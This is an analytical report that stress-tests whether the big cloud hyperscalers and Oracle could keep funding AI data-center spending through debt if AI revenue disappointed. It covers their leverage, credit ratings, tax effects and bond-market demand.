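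*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes this kind of circular revenue at Amazon. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024, and Anthropic made AWS its main cloud and training partner. Anthropic's spending produced revenue for AWS, while Amazon's stake in Anthropic gained value as other investors bought in at higher prices. Grogan argues that Amazon therefore had little reason to press Anthropic to spend less on computing, though an ordinary investor might have done so.

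The incentive is real, but Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is too small to explain most of the revenue it receives from the company. Grogan puts the total investment at about $13 billion. Microsoft received $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and another $10 billion in the next three months, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German-language report. Even if OpenAI had saved all of Microsoft's investment to spend on Microsoft's services in those fifteen months, at least $21 billion of its payments must have come from other sources.

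The money OpenAI paid Microsoft came from OpenAI's own customers and from outside investors. Both sources are new money to Microsoft, but they would not last equally long. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. OpenAI's business with Microsoft now runs at about $40 billion a year, which leaves little for its staff and other suppliers. OpenAI therefore still needs cash from investors, so some of Microsoft's AI revenue depends on them too.

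Hyperscalers also buy from one another. Amazon listed Meta among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements. Payments from Meta raise Amazon's operating cash flow and lower Meta's, so they add nothing to the combined total. If Meta stopped buying, Amazon would lose cash, part of which the table includes in AI revenue, and Meta would save roughly the same amount.

### What happens if laboratories cannot pay

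AI laboratories often reserve computing under take-or-pay contracts, which oblige them to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule* explains that payments usually start when the capacity is delivered, and that a large data center can take 24 to 36 months to build. Much of the money owed under contracts signed in 2025 and 2026 will therefore fall due in 2027 and 2028. A cloud company that builds the data center itself pays for construction before it knows whether the customer can pay.

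The same article reports an analysis that projects OpenAI's finances if nobody invests more. Under OpenAI's own revenue plan, its computing commitments would exceed 200% of its revenue at their peak in 2027. Its uncovered computing costs would total about $375 billion from 2026 to 2030, and it would run out of cash in the first quarter of 2027. However, OpenAI could raise more capital, renegotiate its contracts, or sublet capacity.

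Contracts of this kind make up much of the companies' order backlogs, which are sales that customers have committed to but the companies have not yet delivered. Microsoft's commercial backlog grew 73% in the year to September 2026, from $392 billion to $677 billion. During that year, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. If Microsoft had delivered none of that yet, the rest of the backlog would have grown only about 9%. OpenAI has probably used some of it, which would mean the rest grew faster, but OpenAI still accounts for most of the increase.

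Alphabet's backlog was $567.7 billion. Only $16.8 billion of this (3%) was due from Crux AI, which Google partly owns, Rijo reported.

A laboratory in trouble would probably first pay late. The cloud company would still record the revenue, but the laboratory would owe it more and its operating cash flow would fall. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion in June and $7.2 billion in September. If all of that was for ordinary sales, Microsoft collected about $8.8 billion from OpenAI during the quarter, against $10 billion in sales. The September balance equals about 66 days of sales, which is not unusual for a large business customer and is not evidence of distress.

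If the trouble continued, the two sides would probably change the contract by delaying deliveries or lowering the price. Cash from the backlog would then arrive later, or the backlog would shrink. Microsoft could rent the servers to someone else, but in a stress test where AI revenue is disappointing everywhere, other customers would pay less too.

If OpenAI stopped paying entirely and Microsoft found no replacement, Microsoft would lose about $8 billion of cash a quarter, assuming each dollar of lost revenue reduces cash by 80 cents. It would also lose the $7.2 billion it was already owed. Its operating cash flow would fall to about $50 billion, which would still cover its current capex of $39.4 billion, but it would be left with data centers it had built for OpenAI.

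### Tax write-offs that depend on growth

Part of the cash flow in the table comes from a tax rule that rewards rising capex. Since 2025, US law has again let companies deduct the full cost of servers and similar equipment from taxable profit in the first year. In their published accounts, companies still spread the cost over the equipment's life.

If Alder spread the cost of its $60 billion of servers over six years, it would deduct $10 billion a year. An immediate write-off lets it deduct an extra $50 billion this year, which cuts its tax bill by $12.5 billion at a 25% rate. But it will have nothing left to deduct for those servers in the next five years. The table compares its tax under the two methods.

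| Year | Tax saved if Alder buys $60 billion of servers every year | Tax saved if Alder buys servers only in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2 | $10.0 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| 3 | $7.5 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| 4 | $5.0 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| 5 | $2.5 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| 6 | 0 | −$2.5 billion |

Alder continues to save money each year only if its purchases keep growing. If purchases hold steady, the yearly saving shrinks to nothing by the sixth year, and if they stop, Alder pays back everything it saved.

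If equipment makes up 60% of the four hyperscalers' capex, lasts six years, and spending on it has grown 70% a year, immediate deductions would exceed depreciation by about $65 billion a quarter. At a 21% tax rate, that could add as much as $14 billion to quarterly operating cash flow, or 8% of the total. The true amount is probably lower because some of the equipment is outside the United States.

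The rule also reduces how much cash a company saves by cutting capex. If it cancels $1 of server purchases, it loses a deduction worth 21 cents this year, so it saves only 79 cents.

Companies can use these deductions immediately only if they have enough taxable profit. The central estimate for Alphabet assumes that losing $15.6 billion of AI revenue would save it $3.3 billion in tax. Alphabet paid only $3.7 billion of income tax in the quarter, so it could save little more than that. Once the tax savings ran out, each further dollar of lost revenue would cost it almost a dollar of cash.

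### How fast AI revenue is growing

The revenue that the stress test removes is growing quickly. Google Cloud's revenue grew 82% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Alphabet (2026), and 103% in the third, when it reached $30.7 billion. Its profits accounted for about four-fifths of the increase in Alphabet's operating income. AWS revenue grew 39%, its fastest rate in nearly five years, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, projects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

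The laboratories' own sales have grown less evenly. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about fivefold in the five months to May 2026, while OpenAI's was roughly unchanged in the two months to the end of November, according to the Fortune report. These sales overlap with the cloud companies' revenue. When OpenAI spends a ChatGPT subscriber's payment on renting Azure servers, OpenAI and Microsoft both record that money as revenue.

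Azure, Google Cloud and AWS together had about $110 billion of revenue in the September quarter, up 56% from $71 billion a year earlier. Another year of growth at that rate would add about $61 billion of quarterly revenue and, if each added dollar yielded 50 cents of cash, $31 billion of quarterly cash. If the four companies' capex grew 52%, as analysts expect for the wider technology industry in 2027, their quarterly capex would rise by $93 billion. The added cash from cloud revenue would cover only a third of that increase.

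## How much debt could the companies carry?

The four hyperscalers owe about $410 billion, or roughly seven months of their combined EBITDA. If they let their debt rise to two years of EBITDA, they could borrow another $1 trillion. Without AI revenue, their EBITDA would be lower, and they could borrow only about $670 billion. With that much debt, they would probably lose their very high credit ratings, but their earnings would still cover the interest several times over.

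### What the companies owe and earn

| $ billion | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt in late November 2026 (estimate) | 40 | 127 | 161 | 84 | 412 |
| Cash and securities | about 90 (Dec. 2025) | 127 (Dec. 2025) | 123 (June 2026) | 82 (Sept. 2026) | about 420 |
| EBITDA (September quarter × 4) | 220 | 196 | 172 | 124 | 712 |
| **Leverage (debt ÷ EBITDA)** | **0.2** | **0.6** | **0.9** | **0.7** | **0.6** |
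| A year's interest if all the debt cost 5% | 2.0 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 20.6 |
| Moody's rating | Aaa | Aa2 | A1 | Aa3 | |
| S&P rating | AAA | AA+ | AA | AA− | |

The ratings date from between late 2025 and March 2026. The debt figures are estimates because the companies have borrowed so much since their last full accounts. Amazon had $128.9 billion of long-term debt at the end of June, about twice as much as six months earlier, and had raised $67.0 billion of it in that time. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, counts about $99 billion of Amazon bonds by late November, which implies another $32 billion since June.

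Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion during 2025 (Gerut, 2026, *Google, Meta and the AI 'hyperscalers'*). Brill counts about $80 billion of new bonds since then. Meta ended 2025 with about $59 billion of debt and has since added $25 billion. Microsoft owes about $40 billion and is the only one of the four not to have sold bonds in 2026. These estimates do not subtract repayments, which have been small so far. Amazon, for example, repaid $5.0 billion of long-term debt in the year to June.

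A broader definition of debt gives a higher total. Gerut put the debt of the four companies and Oracle at roughly $420 billion in March, including about $124 billion at Oracle. That leaves about $296 billion for the other four, about $85 billion more than they owed in bonds and loans at the end of 2025. Finance leases, which resemble loans, probably explain much of the difference.

EBITDA also takes some estimating. Alphabet's operating income was $40.6 billion in the September quarter, and Rijo reported depreciation of $8.4 billion, so its EBITDA was about $49 billion. Amazon's depreciation can be estimated from its balance sheet. It started 2026 with $357.0 billion of property and equipment and added about $119 billion in six months, including equipment it had received but not yet paid for. Without depreciation, the total would have been about $476 billion, but Amazon reported $446 billion.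 The $30 billion difference is roughly the depreciation for the six months, or $15 billion a quarter.

For Microsoft and Meta, the table uses an assumed depreciation of 23% of capex, midway between about 16% at Alphabet and 30% at Amazon. Meta's EBITDA leaves out the $10 billion settlement charge.

The companies have about as much cash as debt, but they could not use all of the cash to repay lenders. In June, Amazon held $123.0 billion in cash and owed $147.4 billion in accounts payable, mostly unpaid bills from suppliers.

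Not all the borrowed money goes into data centers. In the first half of 2026, Amazon's free cash flow was −$24.9 billion, and it spent another $39.8 billion on takeovers, stakes in private companies and similar investments. Together these almost exactly matched the long-term debt it had raised. A company that buys shares in AI laboratories uses debt capacity that could have paid for construction, even if some of the money returns later as cloud revenue.

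### How rating agencies judge them

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Moody's scale starts at Aaa, followed by Aa1, Aa2, Aa3 and A1. The equivalent S&P grades are AAA, AA+, AA, AA− and A+. Anything below Baa3 or BBB− is "junk", which many bond funds are not allowed to buy.

Under its general method, S&P grades a company's business on its industry and competitive position, then grades its finances, mainly on debt to EBITDA and a similar ratio that uses cash earnings after interest and tax. The two grades give a starting point for the rating, which analysts adjust for factors such as the company's debt policy. The table shows S&P's published boundaries for a company with the strongest possible business grade.

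| Debt ÷ EBITDA, as S&P calculates it | S&P's term for the financial risk | Starting point for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Minimal | AAA or AA+ |
| 1.5 to 2 | Modest | AA |
| 2 to 3 | Intermediate | A+ or A |
| 3 to 4 | Significant | A− |
| 4 to 5 | Aggressive | BBB |
| Above 5 | Highly leveraged | BBB− or BB+ |

On this scale, a hyperscaler could double its leverage and still have strong finances. At a ratio between two and three, it would probably fall into the single-A range, at least four grades down for Microsoft. S&P does not automatically downgrade a company that crosses a boundary, because it considers forecasts as well as past results. It also sets downgrade triggers for individual companies, which can be stricter than the general boundaries. Moody's considers a similar mix of size, business strength, profitability, debt and financial policy.

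Both agencies add lease liabilities to debt. S&P then subtracts cash that the company could readily use to repay its loans, while Moody's standard ratio does not. The treatment of cash makes a large difference to Amazon's leverage in June:

| Measure of Amazon's debt | Debt, $ billion | Annual EBITDA, $ billion | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term debt | 128.9 | 163 | 0.8 |
| Plus long-term lease liabilities | 223.2 | 178 | 1.3 |
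| Minus cash and securities | 100.2 | 178 | 0.6 |

EBITDA is higher in the second and third rows because an agency that treats a lease as debt must also treat the rent as a repayment, not as a running cost. Amazon pays about $15.6 billion a year on its operating leases. Its leverage after subtracting cash has probably risen since June, because its twelve-month free cash flow fell from −$7.6 billion to −$42.4 billion in the next quarter.

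Even the adjusted figures leave out leases on buildings that are not yet ready. They also leave out renewals unless the company is "reasonably certain" to renew, as Moody's warned investors in February. If Alder, the invented company, signs a five-year lease with an option for ten more years, its balance sheet may show only the first five. Alphabet has $130.5 billion in leases that have not started, Rijo reported, which is slightly more than its estimated debt.

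In August 2026, S&P forecast negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 for the four hyperscalers, Oracle and SpaceX, with no recovery until 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. S&P thought 2028 could be a turning point, when AI sales would speed up revenue growth and capex would grow more slowly. A rating agency that expects such a recovery can tolerate a few years of rising debt, but S&P would have less reason to do so in the stress test, where the extra AI revenue never arrives.

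Even after a downgrade, the companies would be far from losing access to credit. Moody's rates Oracle Baa2, six grades below Alphabet and only two above junk. Oracle also had far more debt relative to its size, yet Brill reports that it sold $25 billion of bonds in 2026.

### Room to borrow at three limits

A company's room to borrow under a given limit is

additional room = (chosen leverage × EBITDA) − existing debt

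With a limit of two, Amazon could borrow (2 × 172) − 161, or $183 billion. The stress test subtracts the AI revenue estimated earlier from EBITDA. That revenue was $57 billion a year at Microsoft, $62 billion at Alphabet and $52 billion at Amazon. The test assumes the companies keep paying all the running costs of their AI data centers, as in the central estimate of legacy cash flow.

| Additional room, $ billion | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Total |
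|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With AI revenue** (EBITDA) | 220 | 196 | 172 | 124 | 712 |
| Limit of 1 × EBITDA | 180 | 69 | 11 | 40 | 300 |
| Limit of 2 × EBITDA | 400 | 265 | 183 | 164 | 1,012 |
| Limit of 3 × EBITDA | 620 | 461 | 355 | 288 | 1,724 |
| **Without AI revenue** (EBITDA) | 163 | 134 | 120 | 124 | 541 |
| Limit of 1 × EBITDA | 123 | 7 | −41 | 40 | 129 |
| Limit of 2 × EBITDA | 286 | 141 | 79 | 164 | 670 |
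| Limit of 3 × EBITDA | 449 | 275 | 199 | 288 | 1,211 |

Losing AI revenue cuts the companies' combined EBITDA by 24%. With debt limited to two times EBITDA, it cuts the amount they could still borrow by 34%, because their existing debt stays the same. The amount Amazon could still borrow falls by more than half. With a limit of one times EBITDA, Amazon would already be $41 billion over the limit, and Alphabet could borrow almost nothing more.

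The totals overstate how far borrowing could support construction, because Microsoft has 43% of the borrowing room in the stress test under a limit of two, but needs it least. The other three companies have $384 billion of room combined, including $141 billion for Alphabet, less than its planned capex for 2026.

The choice of debt limit affects the totals more than most of the uncertainty about EBITDA does. Raising the limit from two to three times EBITDA adds $541 billion of borrowing capacity in the stress test. If depreciation at Microsoft and Meta were 30% of capex, as at Amazon, the limit of two would allow only about $42 billion more. Using the broader definition of debt would lower every total by $85 billion.

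In the low estimate of legacy cash flow, the companies lose all their cloud business. Their combined EBITDA would then fall to about $439 billion, and they could borrow about $470 billion more under a limit of two times EBITDA.

These calculations assume constant EBITDA, although the legacy businesses are growing. If legacy EBITDA grew 10% in a year, the limit of two times EBITDA would allow another $108 billion of debt. Growth in advertising and software can therefore support some new debt even without AI revenue, but a recession would reduce the amount the companies could carry.

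### Could they pay the interest?

Interest would not be the first problem. Investors were buying hyperscaler bonds at yields near 5% in March, according to Gerut. Analysts often measure a borrower's safety by interest coverage, which here means EBITDA divided by annual interest:

coverage = EBITDA ÷ (debt × interest rate) = 1 ÷ (leverage × interest rate)

With leverage of two and an interest rate of 5%, coverage is 1 ÷ (2 × 0.05), or 10. With leverage of three and a rate of 8%, it is still about 4. Current coverage without AI revenue would be about 26, even if the companies had to refinance all their existing debt at 5%.

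Amazon's interest costs are rising quickly from a low base. Its interest expense was $1.3 billion in the June quarter, up from $0.5 billion a year earlier. Operating income was 21 times interest expense, down from 37 times a year earlier. Amazon's actual interest costs are somewhat higher than the reported expense, because accounting rules let companies add interest on money borrowed for construction to the cost of the building. That interest reduces profit later, as depreciation.

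A company with high coverage may still be unable to both pay its interest and keep building. In the stress test, debt equal to two years of EBITDA would be about $1.08 trillion, with annual interest of $54 billion. The legacy businesses could afford that interest, but the money would otherwise pay for about four weeks of the four companies' capex.

### How quickly the debt has grown

At the end of 2025, the companies' debt seemed to be getting easier to carry. Bank of America analysts expected the debt of the four hyperscalers and Oracle to have grown from $356 billion in 2023 to $433 billion in 2025, and their operating cash flow from $378 billion to $577 billion (Ma, 2025, *AI hyperscalers have room for ‘elevated debt issuance’*). The ratio of debt to operating cash flow would therefore have fallen from 0.94 to 0.75. However, the analysts thought Oracle had little capacity for more debt.

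Bank of America also expected capex to reach $632 billion in 2029. In the September 2026 quarter, the four hyperscalers' capex was already running at $714 billion a year, even without Oracle. The bank's forecast for operating cash flow has held up better. It expected $1.1 trillion by 2029, which requires growth of about 18% a year. In the September quarter, the four companies' operating cash flow was running at $701 billion a year, already 21% above the five-company figure for 2025.

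Borrowing in 2026 has probably reversed most of the improvement in the ratio of debt to operating cash flow. By Brill's count, the five companies sold $229 billion of bonds, which would raise Bank of America's total for their debt to $662 billion before repayments. Dividing that by the four hyperscalers' $701 billion of operating cash flow gives 0.94 again. Including Oracle's cash flow would lower the ratio slightly.

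Brill, who manages bond investments at the asset manager Invesco, compares the increase in debt with the increase in EBITDA. Since the end of 2024, hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion and their annual EBITDA by $323 billion. Leverage on the new debt is therefore only about 1.1, equivalent to about fourteen months of the additional EBITDA. Invesco may own some of these bonds, but other investors can check the figures.

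But much of the extra EBITDA probably came from AI. If the $171 billion of annual AI revenue in the stress test had all been added since the end of 2024 and then disappeared, the increase in EBITDA would shrink to $152 billion, and leverage on the new debt would be 2.4. This overstates AI's contribution, because Microsoft already had some AI revenue in 2024. Even so, lenders who seem to be relying on advertising and office software are also relying on AI.

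Brill's forecast depends even more on AI. It projects that hyperscaler EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, more than doubling, and that free cash flow will fall to about −$200 billion in 2027 before turning positive by 2029. If EBITDA did double, the companies could carry twice as much debt at the same leverage, but the stress test excludes most of that growth.

### Debt that outlasts the chips

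Because EBITDA leaves out depreciation, it can hide how quickly the cost of short-lived equipment is rising. Suppose the four companies kept capex at the September quarter's rate, with 60% going to equipment that lasts six years and 40% to buildings that last twenty. Each year of purchases would add about $86 billion to annual depreciation. The table shows the effect over two years, assuming no AI revenue, no growth in the legacy businesses, and no old equipment reaching the end of its life.

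| $ billion a year, without AI revenue | Now | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 541 | 541 |
| Depreciation | 162 | 333 |
| **Operating income** | **379** | **208** |
| Operating income ÷ interest, if debt were 2 × EBITDA | 7.0 | 3.9 |

A lender who looked only at EBITDA would see no change, although operating income had fallen by 45%. Today's $412 billion of debt equals about 1.1 years of legacy operating income. After two years, the same debt would equal two years of that income, excluding any new borrowing.

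Long loans make this problem less urgent but do not remove it. Gerut reported that investors were buying 30- or 40-year hyperscaler bonds, and that Alphabet had sold a 100-year bond. Such bonds protect a company from having to refinance during a bad year. But a company that buys servers with a 40-year bond will have to replace them about six times before it repays the loan.

A company whose AI services earned nothing could choose not to replace its chips. It would still record the depreciation, but its capex would fall and it could use the cash to repay debt. EBITDA is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a company could repay its lenders if it stopped building. It is a much poorer guide to how much the company can borrow while it keeps building, because it then has to pay for replacement chips as well as new data centers.

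## How much would bond investors buy, and at what price?

Investors may not want another $100 billion of a company's bonds, even if the company could carry the debt. The four hyperscalers have not reached that point. Together with Oracle, they sold about $254 billion of bonds in the first eleven months of 2026. Investors have charged the weaker borrowers more, but an extra percentage point of interest on $500 billion of new debt would cost only $5 billion a year. If bond investors do stop construction, they are more likely to do it by refusing to lend more to the same few companies at any interest rate than by charging them more.

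### Who buys the bonds

The main buyers of investment-grade bonds, meaning those rated above junk, are insurers, pension funds and investment funds. Life insurers and pension funds owe money decades from now, so they like bonds that pay a known amount for 30 or 40 years. Banks and corporate treasurers usually prefer bonds that mature within a few years.

Many funds copy an index, a list of bonds in which each borrower's weight usually depends on how much debt it has outstanding. Suppose investors own $10 trillion of investment-grade bonds, including $100 billion from Alder, the invented company. Alder's weight is 1%, so a fund that copies the index puts 1% of its money into Alder's bonds. If Alder sells another $100 billion, its weight rises to about 2%, and the fund has to buy more, regardless of what its managers think of data centers. Other managers can choose their own bonds, but their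 clients often compare the results with the index, so they rarely ignore a large borrower.

Limits on exposure to a single borrower work in the opposite direction. If every investor in the example put at most 2% of its money into any one company, they could hold at most

2% × $10.1 trillion = $202 billion

of Alder's bonds. Alder already owes $200 billion, so it could sell almost no more at any interest rate. If investors with half the money had a limit of 5% instead, the maximum would be about $350 billion. The practical maximum would be lower, because some investors would not want to buy as much as their rules allowed. Real limits vary from fund to fund, and some cover a whole industry as well as each company in it.

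A borrower can reach more investors by selling bonds in several currencies. A German insurer that will pay its customers in euros would rather own euro bonds than risk a fall in the dollar. Amazon sold €14.5 billion of bonds in Europe in March, the same week it sold $37 billion in the United States, according to *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026). A company that sells euro bonds has to repay in euros, so it needs income in euros or a contract with a bank to exchange the payments.

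Selling several maturities at once helps in a similar way, because a bank can buy the two-year bonds and a life insurer can buy the 40-year ones. Neither method helps with a global fund that counts all of a company's bonds toward one limit.

### How much the companies sold in 2026

| Bonds sold in 2026, $ billion | In US dollars | In other currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | 36 | 99 |
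| Alphabet | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Meta | 25 | – | 25 |
| Microsoft | 25 | – | 25 |
| Oracle | 25 | – | 25 |
| **Total** | **183** | **71** | **254** |

All the figures except Microsoft's come from Brill, who wrote on November 30 that every major hyperscaler except Microsoft had issued debt in 2026. But Microsoft had sold $25 billion of bonds on October 29, its first such sale since 2017. *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026) reports that when Reuters asked about the sale, Microsoft pointed to a regulatory filing that confirmed it but did not give its size. Microsoft then announced the $25 billion figure, according to *Microsoft Prices $25 Bln Of Senior Unsecured Notes Offering* (dpa-AFX, 2026). Brill's figures for dollar bonds add up to $158 billion, and Microsoft's sale brings the total to $183 billion, close to the $182.0 billion that Atkins counts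 for the five companies.

The sale raises Microsoft's estimated debt from $40 billion to about $65 billion, which is only 0.3 times annual EBITDA. Under the stress test's limit of two times EBITDA, the sale lowers the four hyperscalers' remaining borrowing capacity from $670 billion to $645 billion.

Borrowing on this scale is new for these companies. *By the Numbers*, an article in the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer, which is written for large investors, gives figures from the asset manager Vanguard for US bond sales by the same five companies.

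| Year | Bonds sold, $ billion | Share of all new US investment-grade bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50.0 | 4% |
| 2021 | 41.7 | 4% |
| 2022 | 47.9 | 6% |
| 2023 | 17.2 | 2% |
| 2024 | 20.1 | 2% |
| 2025 | 93.3 | 6% |
| 2026, to July | 132.0 | 11% |

Alphabet's August bond sale and Microsoft's in October, at $25 billion each, bring the 2026 total to $182 billion, about nine times the total for all of 2024.

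Even so, most new bonds come from other borrowers. US companies issued $1.9 trillion of bonds through August, 29.8% more than a year earlier, according to Brill. The five companies sold about $157 billion of that, or 8%. This is lower than their 11% share of investment-grade bonds because the $1.9 trillion also includes junk bonds. The five companies may have contributed as little as $64 billion of the roughly $436 billion increase, since they sold $93 billion in all of 2025.

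Comparing total bond sales understates how much new money investors have to find for the hyperscalers. When an ordinary company sells bonds to repay old ones, its lenders get back roughly as much as they put in. The hyperscalers had little old debt to repay, so nearly every dollar they borrow has to come from investors' new savings or from money that would have gone to someone else.

They also compete with other companies for money to build AI. Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* reports estimates of $300 billion to $570 billion for all AI-related bond sales in 2026, including those by chip makers and utilities. By Atkins's count, ten of the 21 largest bond sales in history took place in 2026. Nvidia, SpaceX and the software company Salesforce each sold $25 billion of bonds.

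### What the heavy borrowing did to prices

Investors measure the price of a company's debt mainly by its credit spread, the extra yield it pays above government bonds of the same maturity. They count spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. In late November, the average investment-grade spread was still in the high 70s, according to Brill, so the hyperscalers' borrowing had not made credit noticeably more expensive for other borrowers. Total yields, which include the government rate, were near the 80th percentile for the past decade. High total yields help sell bonds, because an insurer that owes fixed payments may care more about the total yield than about the spread.

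Prices for the technology companies' own debt did move. According to 张's Chinese-language report, *微软时隔逾九年重返美国高评级债市*, Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds on August 6, and no other top-rated hyperscaler followed until Microsoft twelve weeks later. By mid-September, the cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt against default had risen. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, noted that the cost of insuring banks' debt had not, and concluded that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers' own ability to repay. The timing fits a market with too many new bonds after Alphabet's sale, but it does not prove that the sale made the insurance more expensive. Companies also tend to avoid selling bonds shortly before they report results, which would explain part of the twelve-week gap.

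John Queen, a bond manager at Capital Group, told the trade publication Chief Investment Officer that some big technology companies rated AA or A were paying as much to borrow as companies rated BBB or BB, which is a junk rating. Queen did not name the companies, but his description does not fit Microsoft, which is rated AAA.

Investors placed $115 billion of orders for Microsoft's $25 billion of bonds, according to *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026, in Swedish). That demand let the banks running the sale cut the spread on the 40-year bonds from an opening offer of 135 basis points to 105. The opening offer was close to the spread on similar bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, according to *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (InternetUA, 2026, in Ukrainian). If that comparison is right, Microsoft's better rating and the scarcity of its bonds saved it about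 0.3 percentage points a year in interest.

The orders do not show that Microsoft could have borrowed $115 billion. Investors often ask for more bonds than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction of their order, and some drop out when the banks cut the spread.

A company usually has to offer a slightly higher yield on new bonds than on its existing ones, a difference known as the new-issue concession. Microsoft's new 30-year bonds paid a spread of 95 basis points. Its existing bonds due in 2057, which have about the same time left to run, were trading at a spread of 74, so the concession was roughly 21 basis points. This may be an overestimate, because some investors prefer bonds like the old ones, which pay a lower coupon (the fixed yearly interest) and trade well below face value. On the whole $25 billion, a concession of that size would cost Microsoft about $53 million a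 year, which is less than it spends on capex in three hours.

Microsoft pays more to borrow than it did in 2017 because government yields have roughly doubled, from about 2.45% to 4.9%, and not because lenders see it as riskier. Its ten-year bonds then had a coupon of 3.3%, according to Microsoft (2017), and a spread of 85 basis points. In October 2026 the coupon was 5.55% and the spread was only 65 basis points. Microsoft has to repay $4 billion of the 2017 bonds in February 2027, and replacing them with debt at 5.55% would add $90 million a year in interest.

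Some of the demand for bonds may still depend on AI. When Moody's confirmed Microsoft's rating in August, it cited the company's relationship with OpenAI and projected revenue growth of 18% to 19% over the next couple of years, partly from Azure. In the stress test, much of that growth would not happen. Microsoft would still owe little compared with its earnings, but Moody's would have less reason to keep the top rating.

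### Oracle, the borrower nearest its limit

Oracle has gone further than any of the four in spending more than it earns. Its capex rose from 47% of operating cash flow in fiscal 2022 to 174% in fiscal 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow*. In fiscal 2026 it had to find another 74 cents for capex for each dollar of operating cash flow, before paying dividends. The Next Web puts Oracle's credit rating one notch above junk, which is a notch lower than the Baa2 that Moody's had given it by March.

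Lenders can insure against a default by buying a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. InternetUA reported a fee of about 275 basis points for Oracle in late October, compared with 116 for Meta. Insuring $100 million of Oracle's debt therefore cost $2.75 million a year. A common approximation turns the fee into a chance of default:

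yearly chance of default ≈ fee ÷ share of the loan that lenders would lose

If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the insurance fees imply that the chance of default is about 4.6% a year for Oracle and 1.9% for Meta. The true chances are probably much lower, because sellers of the insurance want a profit for bearing the risk and heavy demand can push up the fees. The fees are therefore more useful for ranking companies by risk than for estimating their chances of default.

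Oracle responded by raising more outside money. It planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion and sold $25 billion of bonds in 2026, leaving $20 billion to $25 billion to come from other sources, such as loans or new shares. It has also paid more for credit. If its spreads matched the default-swap fees, it would pay about $400 million a year more than Meta to borrow $25 billion.

The four hyperscalers could soon look like Oracle on one measure. In the September quarter, their combined capex was 102% of operating cash flow. If the ratio kept rising 38% a year, as on Epoch AI's trend, it would reach Oracle's 174% in about 20 months. Amazon, at 125%, would get there in about a year. Without AI revenue, Alphabet and Amazon would already be close to that level:

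| Capex as a share of operating cash flow | With AI revenue | Without it (central estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 68% | 85% |
| Alphabet | 121% | 172% |
| Amazon | 125% | 166% |
| Meta | 106% | 106% |
| Oracle, fiscal 2026 | 174% | – |

Without the cash that working capital absorbed that quarter, Alphabet's figure in the stress test would be about 109%.

But the ratio measures how fast a company is adding debt and leaves out what it already owes. Oracle started the boom with much more debt for its size, whereas Alphabet and Amazon owe less than a year of EBITDA. Oracle's rating is also close to junk. If it fell that far, many funds would have to stop buying its bonds and might have to sell, so lenders want a higher yield now to cover that risk. Amazon, which has the lowest Moody's rating of the four hyperscalers, would have to fall six grades to become junk.

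The order of events does carry over to companies with stronger finances. Investors kept lending to Oracle when its free cash flow turned negative. Its credit became more expensive, but it could still sell $25 billion of bonds, as much as Microsoft. At a stronger company, spreads should start rising even longer before investors refuse to lend.

### Would a high price or a refusal stop the borrowing?

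In the stress test, the companies could soon need around $500 billion a year from outside. Suppose that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta raised capex by 52%, the rate analysts expect for the wider industry in 2027, while their cash flow without AI revenue stayed the same. They would be short by about $470 billion a year before any payments to shareholders. Borrowing $500 billion at 6% instead of 5% would add

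$500 billion × 1% = $5 billion

to their yearly interest. The four companies spend that much on capex in less than three days. For interest on the new debt to reach even a tenth of their current capex, the rate would have to be about 14%.

A yearly interest bill can make expensive credit look too harmless, because the debt builds up and the companies have to earn enough to repay it. A fairer test is how much the rate adds to the cost of owning a data center. Suppose Alder borrows the full price of its new servers and buildings and repays each loan in equal yearly payments over the asset's life. Each payment is

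payment = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where r is the interest rate and n is the number of years.

| Alder's yearly payments, $ billion | At 5% | At 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Servers: $60 billion over 6 years | 11.8 | 12.2 |
| Buildings: $40 billion over 20 years | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| **Total** | **15.0** | **15.7** |

The extra percentage point of interest raises Alder's yearly cost by about 4%. Servers wear out so quickly that most of each payment goes toward their price rather than interest. Higher component prices had added about 15% to Microsoft's spending plan by April, and interest rates would have to rise by more than three points to increase Alder's costs as much.

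Queen concludes that if managers expect AI investments to return 30% to 50%, another 50 or 100 basis points of interest will not persuade them to borrow less. They will keep selling bonds, so an investor who waits may get a better deal. Brill expects yields to rise and is already holding some money back for that reason. If enough investors waited at once, a bond sale could fail even though the borrower was able to repay. But higher yields would bring some of that money back, which makes a lasting refusal to buy less likely.

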